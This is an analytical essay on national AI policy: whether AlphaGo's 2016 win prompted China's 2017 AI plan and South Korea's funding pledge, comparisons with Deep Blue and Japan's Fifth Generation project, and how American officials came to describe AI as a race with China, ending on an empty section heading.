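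These explanations fit together well, and none of them depends on AlphaGo. Ding concluded that economic benefit was the "primary, immediate driving force" behind China's AI development. But AlphaGo might help explain why the leadership agreed to a national AI plan in the second half of 2016 rather than in 2014 or 2019. A ministry's desire for a bigger role and planners' desire for higher productivity don't explain that timing, because both are always present.

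### What difference did AlphaGo make?

AlphaGo could have caused the plan, in the sense that China would have had none without it. It could also have brought forward a plan that was coming anyway, or given the scientists and officials who already wanted a plan a better argument for it.

AlphaGo probably did not cause the plan. The government already had an AI policy, its planners were working on another, and Chinese companies were asking for more support. Foreign governments were also publishing AI strategies, which Chinese officials followed closely. In 2018 the computer scientist Tan Tieniu gave China's top legislators a lecture on AI, published as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Tan introduced the 2017 plan right after listing countries with national strategies, including the United States, Japan and Germany. The lecture mentions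 AlphaGo only as an example of good research.

The best argument that AlphaGo caused the 2017 plan is that China's earlier AI policies were much smaller. The 2016 action plan ran for three years and treated AI as a branch of internet policy. The 2017 plan ran to 2030, and Li Meng called it China's first systematic document on AI. Without AlphaGo, the government might have continued with modest three-year plans for a while, but it seems very unlikely that China would have gone many years without a national AI strategy.

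There is more reason to think that AlphaGo sped up the government's work on AI. In July 2016 the government announced fifteen science megaprojects to run until 2030, on subjects such as quantum communication and neuroscience. AI wasn't on the list, although AlphaGo had won in Seoul four months before. This counts against the idea that the match shocked the leadership into acting at once, though officials may have settled most of the list before the match. Seven months after the announcement, they added AI as the sixteenth project rather than waiting for the next five-year plan.

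The scientists' proposal was the most direct cause of AI's rise in priority during those months, and AlphaGo may have encouraged the scientists to make it. The White House reports came out in the same period and may also have helped. AlphaGo might have brought the plan forward by a year or by a few weeks, and the available evidence isn't enough to tell which.

The best-supported possibility is that AlphaGo helped people who already wanted a plan. Zha Hongbin, a professor of machine learning at Peking University, told Mozur and Markoff of the New York Times that after AlphaGo "the content of government discussions got much wider and more concrete", and that the government soon created a project on brain-inspired computing. Several other professors told them AlphaGo had changed how officials discussed funding. All of them were describing discussions that were already going on.

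Advocates of AI openly used the match to make their case. In the spring of 2016, *Science and Technology Review* printed a proposal for developing China's AI industry that began with AlphaGo's 4–1 victory and tied AI to Internet Plus and the government's manufacturing policy. At the March 2017 session of parliament, Lei Jun, a deputy and the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, called for a national AI strategy and pointed out that AlphaGo had drawn the public's attention to AI (Liu, 2017, *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI*). Five days later, Wan Gang announced that the government was already writing such a strategy. Lei and the journal used AlphaGo much as the Senate clerk Stewart McClure had used Sputnik to promote the education bill.

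The scientists working on AI 2.0 put less emphasis on the AlphaGo match. The computer scientist Pan Yunhe set out their ideas in December 2016 in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*. The paper mentions AlphaGo as one of several recent breakthroughs, including a system that helped to diagnose leukemia and Baidu's work on translation and smart vehicles. AlphaGo would probably be more prominent in the paper if it had been their main reason for wanting a national programme.

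The clearest official reaction to AlphaGo came from the Chinese military. In April 2016, a month after the Seoul match, military thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, held a workshop on what the games meant for command and decision-making. The analyst Elsa Kania wrote in Lawfare that Chinese military thinking about AI had been influenced "not by a war but by a game". The 2017 plan includes defence, so the workshop's conclusions may have reached its drafters, but no published record shows that they did.

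### What is in the plan?

The State Council set goals for three target years, with monetary values for each. The "core" industry consists of businesses that make AI, while "related" industries use it, so the figures for related industries are much larger.

| Year | Goal for China | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
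| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead the world overall and be its main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

One trillion yuan was then about $150 billion. The plan also called for China to have its first AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI's safety risks by 2025. It listed the country's weaknesses, including a lack of original research, advanced chips and top researchers.

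Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot", because a moonshot has a single clear objective and the plan had dozens of vague ones. He compared it to a child's list for Santa, with little explanation of how China would get everything on it apart from spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to keep various departments happy. Kania, writing in the same analysis, took the plan more seriously as a bid for leadership. She pointed to its detailed research agenda and thought China might eventually surpass the United States. Both agreed that the government would put considerable resources into the plan.

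Li Meng told reporters that the state would handle the most important long-term research and leave the rest to companies, with venture capital sharing the cost. He and a colleague described the research programme as "1+N". The "1" was the new AI megaproject and the "N" was existing programmes on related subjects, from robots to quantum computing, so much of what the government counted as AI research was older work that it had relabelled.

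### How ministries and local governments carried it out

After the State Council issues a national plan, ministries and local governments write their own plans to carry it out. The science ministry held the opening meeting on 15 November 2017. According to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, the ministry named companies to build platforms that others could use, assigning self-driving vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, and medical imaging to Tencent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that the ministry also announced an advisory committee of 27 people, only five of them from industry.

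The industry ministry followed in December with a three-year action plan, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as one of several documents that filled in details of the State Council's plan. It set 2020 targets for products such as connected cars and service robots. The ministry had called in thirty leading companies to help choose the measures. In April 2018 the education ministry told universities to expand AI research and training, in a notice that cites the State Council's plan as its authority in the first sentence. By the end of that year, according to Tan, the governments of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Jiangsu had also issued AI policies.

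Some local governments announced AI funding before the national plan was released. Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, announced a $5 billion AI fund in June 2017, a month before the release. Mozur and Markoff had reported in May that Xiangtan, a little-known city in Hunan province, had pledged $2 billion for robots and AI. Suzhou was offering leading AI companies about $800,000 each to open offices there. These announcements show that local officials were competing for AI companies before Beijing had published any national targets, though not how much the cities later spent.

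### How to tell whether China met the targets

The money targets are hard to check. Ding explains that they refer to gross output, which counts sales to other businesses as well as to final customers. If a company sells a chip for 100 yuan to a camera maker, which then sells the camera for 300 yuan, gross output is 400 yuan, although customers have bought only 300 yuan's worth of cameras. The targets therefore can't be compared directly with figures for market size or value added.

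The starting point is uncertain as well. Ding used an estimate by iiMedia, a Chinese market research firm, that the industry's output was 10 billion yuan in 2016 and about 15 billion in 2017. On those figures, the 2020 target required tenfold growth in three years, but the State Council may have started from a different estimate. Outside forecasts were of little help. Those that McKinsey collected for the world AI market in 2025 varied nearly 200-fold, from $644 million to $126 billion. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* suggests that even the people who wrote the plan might call their targets "educated guesses".

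The biggest problem is that Chinese officials were already using the word "core" in more than one way. In the 2016 action plan, core AI included deep learning research, chips, sensors and computer vision, while smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots were separate categories. At the July 2017 briefing, Li Meng put intelligent robots and smart vehicles in the first tier of the AI industry, along with facial recognition and virtual reality.

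The definition of the AI industry can easily affect its reported size more than growth does. Ding gives the output of China's robot industry in 2017 as $6.8 billion, or about 45 billion yuan, which was three times iiMedia's figure for the entire AI industry. Counting all those robots as core AI would have roughly quadrupled the total. When an official announces that the core industry has passed 400 billion or 1 trillion yuan, the figure can be compared with the 2017 target only if it covers the same industries and measures gross output.

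## How did other governments respond when machines won at chess and Go?

On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee Sedol lost his last game against AlphaGo in Seoul, South Korea's government responded by announcing that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $840 million, on AI by 2020. No government is known to have done anything similar after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. In the early 1980s, however, the United States and Britain started large computing programmes in response to a Japanese project that had not yet built anything.

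### Park's trillion won

South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, openly linked AlphaGo to government policy, whereas in China the link has to be inferred from dates and anonymous remarks. She called the match a wake-up call at a meeting with officials and AI experts that Yonhap's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* (2016) described as "hastily-arranged". Gizmodo, citing *Nature*, quoted her as saying that Korea was "ironically lucky" because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI "before it is too late".

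Park had other reasons to make an announcement. Unemployment among people aged 15 to 29 had just reached a record 12.5 percent, and parliamentary elections were four weeks away. At the same meeting she set up a council to overhaul the country's research spending, and at lunch with business leaders that day she again called for looser labour laws.

South Korea had also done some of the preparation before the match. In August 2015 a state laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, began a study for the president's science advisory council on making the country more competitive in AI. Oh Jin-tae and colleagues (2015) delivered it on 16 December, twelve weeks before the first game. The announcement of 17 March included a new research institute backed by six large companies, which Gizmodo reported was already being planned. This is plausible, because Samsung and Hyundai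 are unlikely to have agreed to a joint institute in the two days after the match.

### How much of the money was new?

A headline figure like 1 trillion won usually mixes new money with money the government was going to spend anyway, and Nature's report has enough detail to begin to separate the two. The 1 trillion won covered five years, and 138.8 billion of it was already in the 2016 budget. That left 861.2 billion for the other four years, or about 215 billion a year, 55 percent more than in 2016. This is a substantial increase, but much smaller than most people would imagine from the headline figure.

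If the government had made no announcement and repeated its 2016 budget for four more years, it would have spent 555 billion won, so only 306 billion of the remaining 861 billion was extra. Even this overstates the increase, because research budgets tend to grow. Lee Dong-wook (2016), an analyst at the state institute that evaluates research spending, projected the existing AI budget forward to 2020. Starting from a slightly lower figure for 2016, he found that the government was already on course to spend 744 billion won over the five years. He estimated the extra money at about 260 billion won, roughly a quarter of the headline figure.

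| What is counted | Billion won, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|
| The announcement | 1,000 |
| After removing the existing 2016 budget | 861 |
| After also removing four more years at the 2016 level | 306 |
| After removing the projected growth of existing programmes instead | about 260 |

What a government counts as AI also matters. In Lee Dong-wook's breakdown of the 2016 budget, brain science received 47.6 billion won, more than a third of the total. Machine learning, the family of methods behind AlphaGo, received 2.9 billion, or about 2 percent, although the experts he surveyed rated it the most important of the core AI technologies. He also described ministries and companies competing fiercely for the new money, some of them by presenting existing projects as AI. Chinese officials similarly relabelled older research a year later.

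Two later announcements may include money from the original trillion won. In April 2016 the science ministry promised 100 billion won for supercomputers, according to a report by FKCCI, the French-Korean chamber of commerce, that mentioned AlphaGo in its first sentence. But high-performance computing was already a category in the AI budget. In August the government announced an AI project worth 768 billion won. Lee Dong-wook, writing after that, still estimated the extra money at 260 billion won, so he seems to have treated the project as part of the original trillion. Adding up the three announcements gives almost 1.9 trillion won, but that total may count some of the money twice.

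### What became of the institute?

The science ministry wanted the new institute to be a "pivot" for the country's AI research. Its six backers were Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, the internet company Naver and the phone companies SK Telecom and KT. Each planned to contribute about 3 billion won, according to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*. The total, about 18 billion won, was less than 2 percent of the government's headline figure. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reported that the ministry said it would pay for core research projects once the companies had set up the institute.

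The institute opened in October 2016, according to SPRi, a Korean software policy institute. It soon lost its most prominent supporter, as parliament impeached Park over a corruption scandal two months later and the constitutional court removed her from office in March 2017. The institute does not seem to have taken on a central role. The business directory BounceWatch lists the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2016, as a start-up with 14 employees working on financial AI and animated characters. Such directories are often out of date, but a national research centre would normally have a larger public record.

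Two Korean academics interviewed by the South China Morning Post in 2017 for *Now it's personal* were unimpressed by the government's enthusiasm. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" after the match and that officials had paid little attention to it before. He thought South Korea had trained too few software engineers and was correcting this a little too late. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor at KAIST, a leading science university, saw little change in the technology itself but thought the government, businesses and the media had at least begun to see its importance.

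There is no good public measure of what the trillion won achieved, and the figures for Korean AI as a whole are mixed. An assessment reported by Jo and Bu in *One Day, Artificial Intelligence Approached* scored the country's AI technology in 2018 at 81.6, behind China, Japan and the United States, which scored 100. McFaul, Chahal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, ranked South Korea third in the world for AI patents filed between 2010 and 2021 but only eleventh for research papers. They also found that investment in Korean AI companies had grown almost every year since 2014. That was two years before AlphaGo played in Seoul, so the fund can't explain all of the growth.

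In February 2025 South Korea's National AI Committee (2025), a presidential body, wrote that Korean models were still at least a year behind American ones and that the country had far too little computing power to develop better models. An opinion article in Asia Economy that year called earlier governments' AI policies "typical failures" and cited South Korea's 2023 rank of 35th out of 38 rich countries at attracting AI talent.

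### Do Korean officials still talk about AlphaGo?

South Korea's recent AI plans are much larger than Park's. In June 2025, the new government of President Lee Jae Myung planned to spend more than 16 trillion won over five years, according to Asia Economy's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide*. On 17 March 2026, exactly ten years after Park's announcement, the science ministry said a state fund would put 10 trillion won into AI that year alone. The aim was to foster a Korean equivalent of Nvidia, according to APP's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*. The fund invests in companies with the aim of recovering its money, so this sum is hard to compare with Park's research spending.

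In June 2026 the South Korean government presented an $880 billion plan for chip factories, data centres and robots (Dina, *South Korea AI investment*, 2026). Most of this can't be public money. In November Lee Jae Myung asked parliament for 21.3 trillion won, about $16 billion, for AI and related projects in 2027, which is less than a fiftieth of the June figure (AsiaOne, *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment*, 2026). Private companies are behind much of the construction. GS Group, for instance, is building a data centre that may cost up to 120 trillion won.

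The 2027 request was easier to interpret than Park's trillion won because Lee Jae Myung said it was nearly twice the 2026 amount, which implies an increase of roughly 10 trillion won in one year. But the total includes semiconductors and robots, so some of the increase could come from reclassifying existing chip industry support as AI spending. There were also complaints about waste. BizHankook's *Government-led AI Bubble* reported that the government had exempted 14 AI projects from the usual feasibility studies and that several ministries were competing to run the same ones.

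AlphaGo now plays little part in the South Korean government's stated reasons for this spending. The National AI Committee's 2025 paper instead cited the sudden success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The national AI action plan of February 2026 gives American and Chinese policies as its background and aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Lim Moon-young, vice-chair of the committee behind the plan, explained that goal to The Financial News (2026) on 9 March, the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's first game in Seoul. He talked about building companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. In a July speech in San Francisco, Lee Jae Myung compared the arrival of AI to the discovery of fire (The Korea Times, 2026).

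By the end of the year he was describing AI as a race and a war. At the groundbreaking for the GS data centre on 28 November, he promised to mobilize the whole government to lead the AI race, according to The Korea Herald (2026). Prokerala (2026) quotes him calling that race "a silent war at the national level".

Officials may still mention AlphaGo on ceremonial occasions, and Koreans certainly remember it. On the tenth anniversary of the match, an editorial in The Financial News assessed how far American and Chinese companies had pulled ahead. The public broadcaster KBS marked the anniversary with a reality series in which Lee Sedol, who retired from Go in 2019, tries jobs that AI can't yet do. The jobs include washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks (Lee Yoon-seo, *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo*, 2026).

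### Deep Blue and the governments that did nothing

Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the strongest chess player in the world, by 3½ points to 2½ in New York in May 1997. Kasparov had won their first match the year before. The result was front-page news in many countries, but there is no record of a government starting an AI programme, raising a research budget or writing a national strategy because of it. The match may have influenced some officials, but a response on the scale of South Korea's would be hard to miss.

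A few American policies that look like responses to Deep Blue's win began before the match. In February 1997, three months before it, President Clinton created an advisory committee on information technology, which later recommended much more money for long-term computing research. In 1996, the Department of Energy ordered supercomputers from the same IBM product line as Deep Blue. It wanted them to simulate nuclear weapons because the United States had stopped testing real ones.

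The United States and Russia had little reason to react when an American company's computer beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. The US government had no foreign rival to catch up with. Kasparov was Russian, and chess had been a matter of national prestige in the Soviet Union, but the Russian government was struggling to pay pensions and wages on time and was in no position to fund a computing programme, even if it had wanted one.

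It was also unclear what a government could have done with Deep Blue's win. In 2016, ministers could point to industries that AlphaGo's deep learning was about to change, but they had no such example for Deep Blue's method at the time of its win.

### The Japanese project that had not won anything

In April 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry opened an institute in Tokyo to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with many thousands of components. Its designers wanted the fifth to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge, run many such steps in parallel, and understand ordinary language. The ministry gave the project ten years, and it eventually cost more than 50 billion yen.

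The United States and Britain responded to Japan's plans before Japan had produced any results. British officials and scientists heard the Japanese present their ideas at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom then recommended a national programme, which the government approved in 1983. The Alvey Programme was worth £350 million over five years, of which the state paid £200 million. In the United States, a group of companies formed a joint research consortium, and Congress later relaxed competition law to reduce the legal risk of such cooperation. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. Its goals included a self-driving military vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots.

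Japan's reputation caused alarm in the 1980s, much as a machine's victory over a human champion did in 2016. Japanese companies had already taken much of the world market for cars, televisions and memory chips, so a Japanese plan to lead in computers sounded believable. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck spread this alarm in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, which urged Americans to respond. Feigenbaum was a leading expert on the kind of AI that Japan was pursuing, and he had co-founded a company that sold it.

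The Western programmes had domestic origins too. DARPA had funded AI research since the 1960s, and the Japanese project gave it a strong argument for a bigger budget. British AI researchers had lost much of their funding after a damning official review in 1973 and hoped to get it back.

The fear that Japan would pull ahead proved misplaced. The Tokyo institute did build working parallel computers, but ordinary commercial machines improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy specialised ones. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry offered its software free to anyone. By then Britain and the United States had spent years and large sums trying to keep up with Japan, though some of the research they funded was useful.

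### Which milestones move governments?

A government might be more likely to act when it can name a rival, someone has already prepared a plan, the public audience is large, and ministers can see a commercial use. The table compares Sputnik, the Fifth Generation project, Deep Blue and AlphaGo on these four factors. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Event | Rival to name | Plan already prepared | Large audience | Visible commercial use | Government response |
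|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | Soviet Union | Yes | Yes | No | NASA and the education act |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Japan | Partly | No | Yes | British and American programmes |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | None | None that used it | Yes | Little | None known |
| AlphaGo in South Korea, 2016 | Google, and richer AI powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 trillion won |
| AlphaGo in China, 2016–17 | Google, and the United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps an earlier or larger national plan |

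A large audience seems to matter least. Deep Blue had one and no government acted, while the Fifth Generation project prompted two governments to spend heavily even though the public had nothing to watch. An audience may still affect how quickly a government moves. Park acted in two days, while Britain took a year and a half after the Tokyo conference. Visible commercial use isn't essential either, since Sputnik had none, though the threat of nuclear missiles was a stronger reason to act.

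A rival and a prepared plan are more likely explanations, because both were present, at least in part, every time a government acted. Naming a rival gives politicians a reason to hurry, and they can announce an existing plan while people are still paying attention. Park would have had little to announce on 17 March without the institute and the existing budget.

These conclusions are inferred from five cases, and governments did nothing in only one of them. Deep Blue's win differed from AlphaGo's in too many ways to say which difference mattered. By 2016 the world economy and the technology had changed, and the losing player came from a different country. The evidence about prepared plans is also one-sided. When a government has acted, historians look for earlier plans and usually find some, because ministries and laboratories are always writing proposals. Nobody has searched the 1997 archives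 as carefully for AI proposals that Deep Blue's win might have helped but did not.

Japan set up an AI strategy council in April 2016, a month after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, according to SPRi's list of national AI measures. The match may have sped this up, but Japan had already opened a national AI research centre in May 2015. Many governments were working on AI in 2016, so timing alone is weak evidence that a decision was a response to AlphaGo.

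## How did American officials come to describe AI as a contest with China?

American officials began describing AI as a contest with China slightly before China published its AI plan in July 2017. In the autumn of 2016, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas opened a hearing by warning against ceding leadership in AI "to China, Russia and other foreign governments", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Early in 2017, a Pentagon report argued that the United States could lose its superiority by giving China access to American technology. China's plan then gave people who were already worried about the country an official text to quote. Over the next seven years the wording hardened, from keeping American "leadership" in 2019 to "racing" towards AGI in 2024.

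### How did Washington read the 2017 plan?

Axios headlined its story on the plan "China declares AI war with U.S.," though the article was mostly about research budgets. The Obama administration had counted about $1 billion a year of unclassified federal spending on AI research in 2015 and 2016. Axios expected China to spend much more, while the Trump administration was trying to cut science funding. Axios also quoted the blogger Derrick Harris, who thought the commercial market was big enough for both countries but that China's military and surveillance spending should worry others.

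Eric Schmidt, Alphabet's chairman, was the most prominent person to take up the warning. In May 2017 he was in Wuzhen, where Google was seeking Chinese partners. That November he told an audience of American security officials and AI researchers that China would catch up by 2020, surpass the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He also rejected the belief among some Americans that Chinese engineers could only copy, saying, "You're crazy to treat them as somehow second class citizens."

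Gregory Allen, then at a Washington think tank, called this speech a wake-up call in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*. He thought China would probably dominate AI and its military uses unless American policy changed massively. He wanted a surge of money and attention like the one after Sputnik, and feared the United States would act too late if it waited for another Sputnik moment. The consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton came closer to treating the plan itself as that moment. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the company and CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest to the space race.

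These readings were partly right. The State Council did describe AI as a focus of international competition, and it wanted China to lead. China also had a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian and military researchers share laboratories and test sites. Allen pointed out that the same site might be used to test a luxury self-driving car one week and a self-driving tank the next.

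But Americans also made the plan sound more aggressive than it was. Allen wrote that China would lead the world by 2025, although the State Council's date was 2030 and its goal for 2025 covered only some technologies. He may have got the earlier date from Schmidt's speech. The State Council used the language of industrial policy rather than war, presenting its 2030 goal as a foundation for becoming "a leading innovation-style nation and an economic power".

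In his 2018 lecture to China's top legislators, Tan called AI "the new high ground in strategic competition for countries around the world". But this was one of four features of AI he listed, along with technical breakthroughs, economic uses and new legal and ethical problems. He also said that general AI was still in its starting phase. An American who read only the line about strategic competition would have got a more alarming picture than the legislators did.

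In January 2018 the Pentagon published a defence strategy that put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. Officials were starting to describe many issues as contests with China, so they would probably have begun describing AI that way in those years even without China's 2017 AI plan.

### What did companies gain from the story?

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in public funding, saying that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company had to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". The New Yorker first reported the episode, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts it.

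Other executives used China to argue against regulation. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was trying to win over the Chinese government. Two years later, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over users' data, he said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

Defence suppliers had a more direct interest in describing AI as a contest with China. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In 2022 his company won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million. Alex Karp of Palantir, another big military supplier, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would.

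Transformer accepts that some of these people sincerely believed in the threat. It may itself be biased because its main funder, as it discloses, is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

Zuckerberg's claim about facial recognition had some basis, despite his financial interest. Chinese teams took the top five places in an international competition in 2018, according to the Belfer Center essay by Graham Allison and Schmidt. Altman's claim about a secret Chinese project was much more specific, and at least one official who heard his pitch was not persuaded.

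### From "leadership" to a Manhattan Project

The first of the main official documents was a fairly mild executive order that President Trump signed on 11 February 2019. Its key phrase was "Continued American leadership in AI is of paramount importance", and it did not name China. In it Trump told agencies to give AI priority within their existing research budgets and to protect AI technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", which readers in Washington would have taken to include China. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser who had previously worked for the investor Peter Thiel, led the work. Between Trump's two terms he was a managing director at Scale AI.

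In 2018, Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Schmidt chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. The other thirteen members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all had an interest in selling cloud computing to the Pentagon.

In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition", which they saw as sharpening its wider rivalry with China. They thought that what China was planning, and how far it had already come, ought to worry every American. They recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment, and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers. Several commissioners' employers stood to gain from those ties, and Schmidt was still a large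 shareholder in Alphabet.

Congress would have struggled to find fifteen people who understood the technology and had no stake in it. Besides calling for rapid progress in AI, the commissioners wanted the United States to seek promises from China and Russia that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

Schmidt had already made the case for alarm in his essay with Allison, published while he chaired the commission. They called AI a race that the United States "can and must win". They wrote that Chinese start-ups received five of every ten dollars of venture capital invested in AI in 2018, while American ones received four. They added that China had filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States that year, though they conceded that patents vary in quality.

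They expected China to have the advantage if the 2020s were mostly about applying existing methods, because it had more data and more people to prepare it, but they favoured the United States if there was another leap like deep learning. American companies went on to lead such a leap. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on a large language model, in November 2022.

According to Transformer, senior Biden administration officials became more concerned after ChatGPT's release that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. In terms of the four kinds of race, they had begun to see AI as one with a finish line. The administration had already restricted China's access to advanced chips the month before ChatGPT came out.

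In Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, speakers also described the contest as one over values. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that company witnesses connected lightly regulated AI with American values and that a number of senators then took up the theme, which the paper calls "AI nationalism". One speaker said China insisted on AI that would "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party". This was broadly accurate, since Chinese rules issued in 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

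The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went furthest, calling in *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report every year on relations with China, and the party leaders in Congress choose its members. The commission published its report on 19 November 2024 and put the AGI programme first among 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. It also wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

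The commissioners offered very little evidence that China was in such a race. In a report of nearly 800 pages, they discussed AGI only in the passages recommending that the United States build it. They also referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Their definition of AGI covered systems "as good as or better than" humans, but then required those systems to surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which would be a much higher standard.

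One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nonetheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He was then a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive and later became an under secretary of state. Two others, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal the following February with Axios (2025), which saw "a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China". Schmidt and Wang had by then done much to spread the idea of a race, but they argued against this version of it in their 2025 strategy paper with Dan Hendrycks.

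The 2030 target in the State Council's 2017 plan still appears in American arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's advice to the second Trump administration, which warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

By January 2026, American officials called AI a race with China so often that Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, complained about it. "I worry to some degree that we just keep saying it," he told a hearing, and asked what strategies the country actually had. Roll Call reported that, that same month, the race was cited by Republican Andy Barr as a reason to burn more coal and by Democrat Gregory Meeks as a reason to sell China fewer chips.

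### How common was race language?

Quotations from officials can't show how common it was to describe AI as a race. The best counts come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. Its *Mainframes* (2020) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs from 2012 to 2019 for a "competition frame", meaning any description of AI as a race between two or more actors. The number of articles using this frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

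The researchers also recorded why each article used the frame. Most used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to argue for change or criticized it. The Americans most often associated with using it to argue for change were from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, the French and Russian governments were mentioned most often. Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world".

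Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then used a program to look for words such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, and compared the result with those for three other ways of describing AI.

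| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was easily the most common of the four, appearing in 1.3 percent of AI articles, but about 97 percent used none of them. Many were financial news. Speeches in Washington emphasized competition much more than these articles did.

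The 2015 peak counts against the idea that the 2017 plan started the race framing, since the peak came before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. The raw numbers did rise, but largely because outlets published much more about AI. On these figures, roughly 56,000 of the AI articles in the corpus are from 2020, nearly half the total for nine years. Some of this growth may only reflect the addition of new outlets to the database.

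The counts combine competition with China and other kinds of competition. A "battle for talent" between Google and Facebook would count, and articles using the frame mentioned Google more than any other organization. PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 uses. The share of articles about a contest with China could therefore have risen after 2017 while the total share fell. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that future researchers separate rivalry between states from rivalry between companies.

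The search also missed some articles. In a sample of 250, the researchers found six that arguably used a frame the program had overlooked. If the same error rate held for all the articles without a detected frame, the program missed about 2,900 articles, almost as many as the 3,207 it found. The four frames together might then appear in about 5 percent of articles, which is still a small share. The database also left out The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, which cover Washington closely.

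Imbrie and colleagues noticed that specialist foreign-policy outlets used the competition frame less after 2015, while general outlets kept using it. They suggested that the specialists may have passed it on to everyone else. This is plausible, but their only evidence was the timing.

In 2018 Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding reported that Google searches for "AI arms race" had returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and now returned more than 50,000. Google's totals are unreliable, but an increase of that size is unlikely to be an accident. The increase is also consistent with the CSET results, because a specific phrase can spread quickly even while the broader language of competition becomes less common.

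*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that AI came up in congressional legislation and official reports more than three times as often in the 2019–2020 session as in the previous one. That session produced 173 pieces of legislation that focused on AI or mentioned it. This count measures general interest in AI, since a bill about AI in hospitals counts as much as one about beating China. The 2026 analysis of the Senate hearings examined themes but did not measure how often they appeared. There seems to be no comparable count for the years since ChatGPT's release, when the description of AI as a race probably spread most.

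### Does the rhetoric draw on older anti-Chinese imagery?

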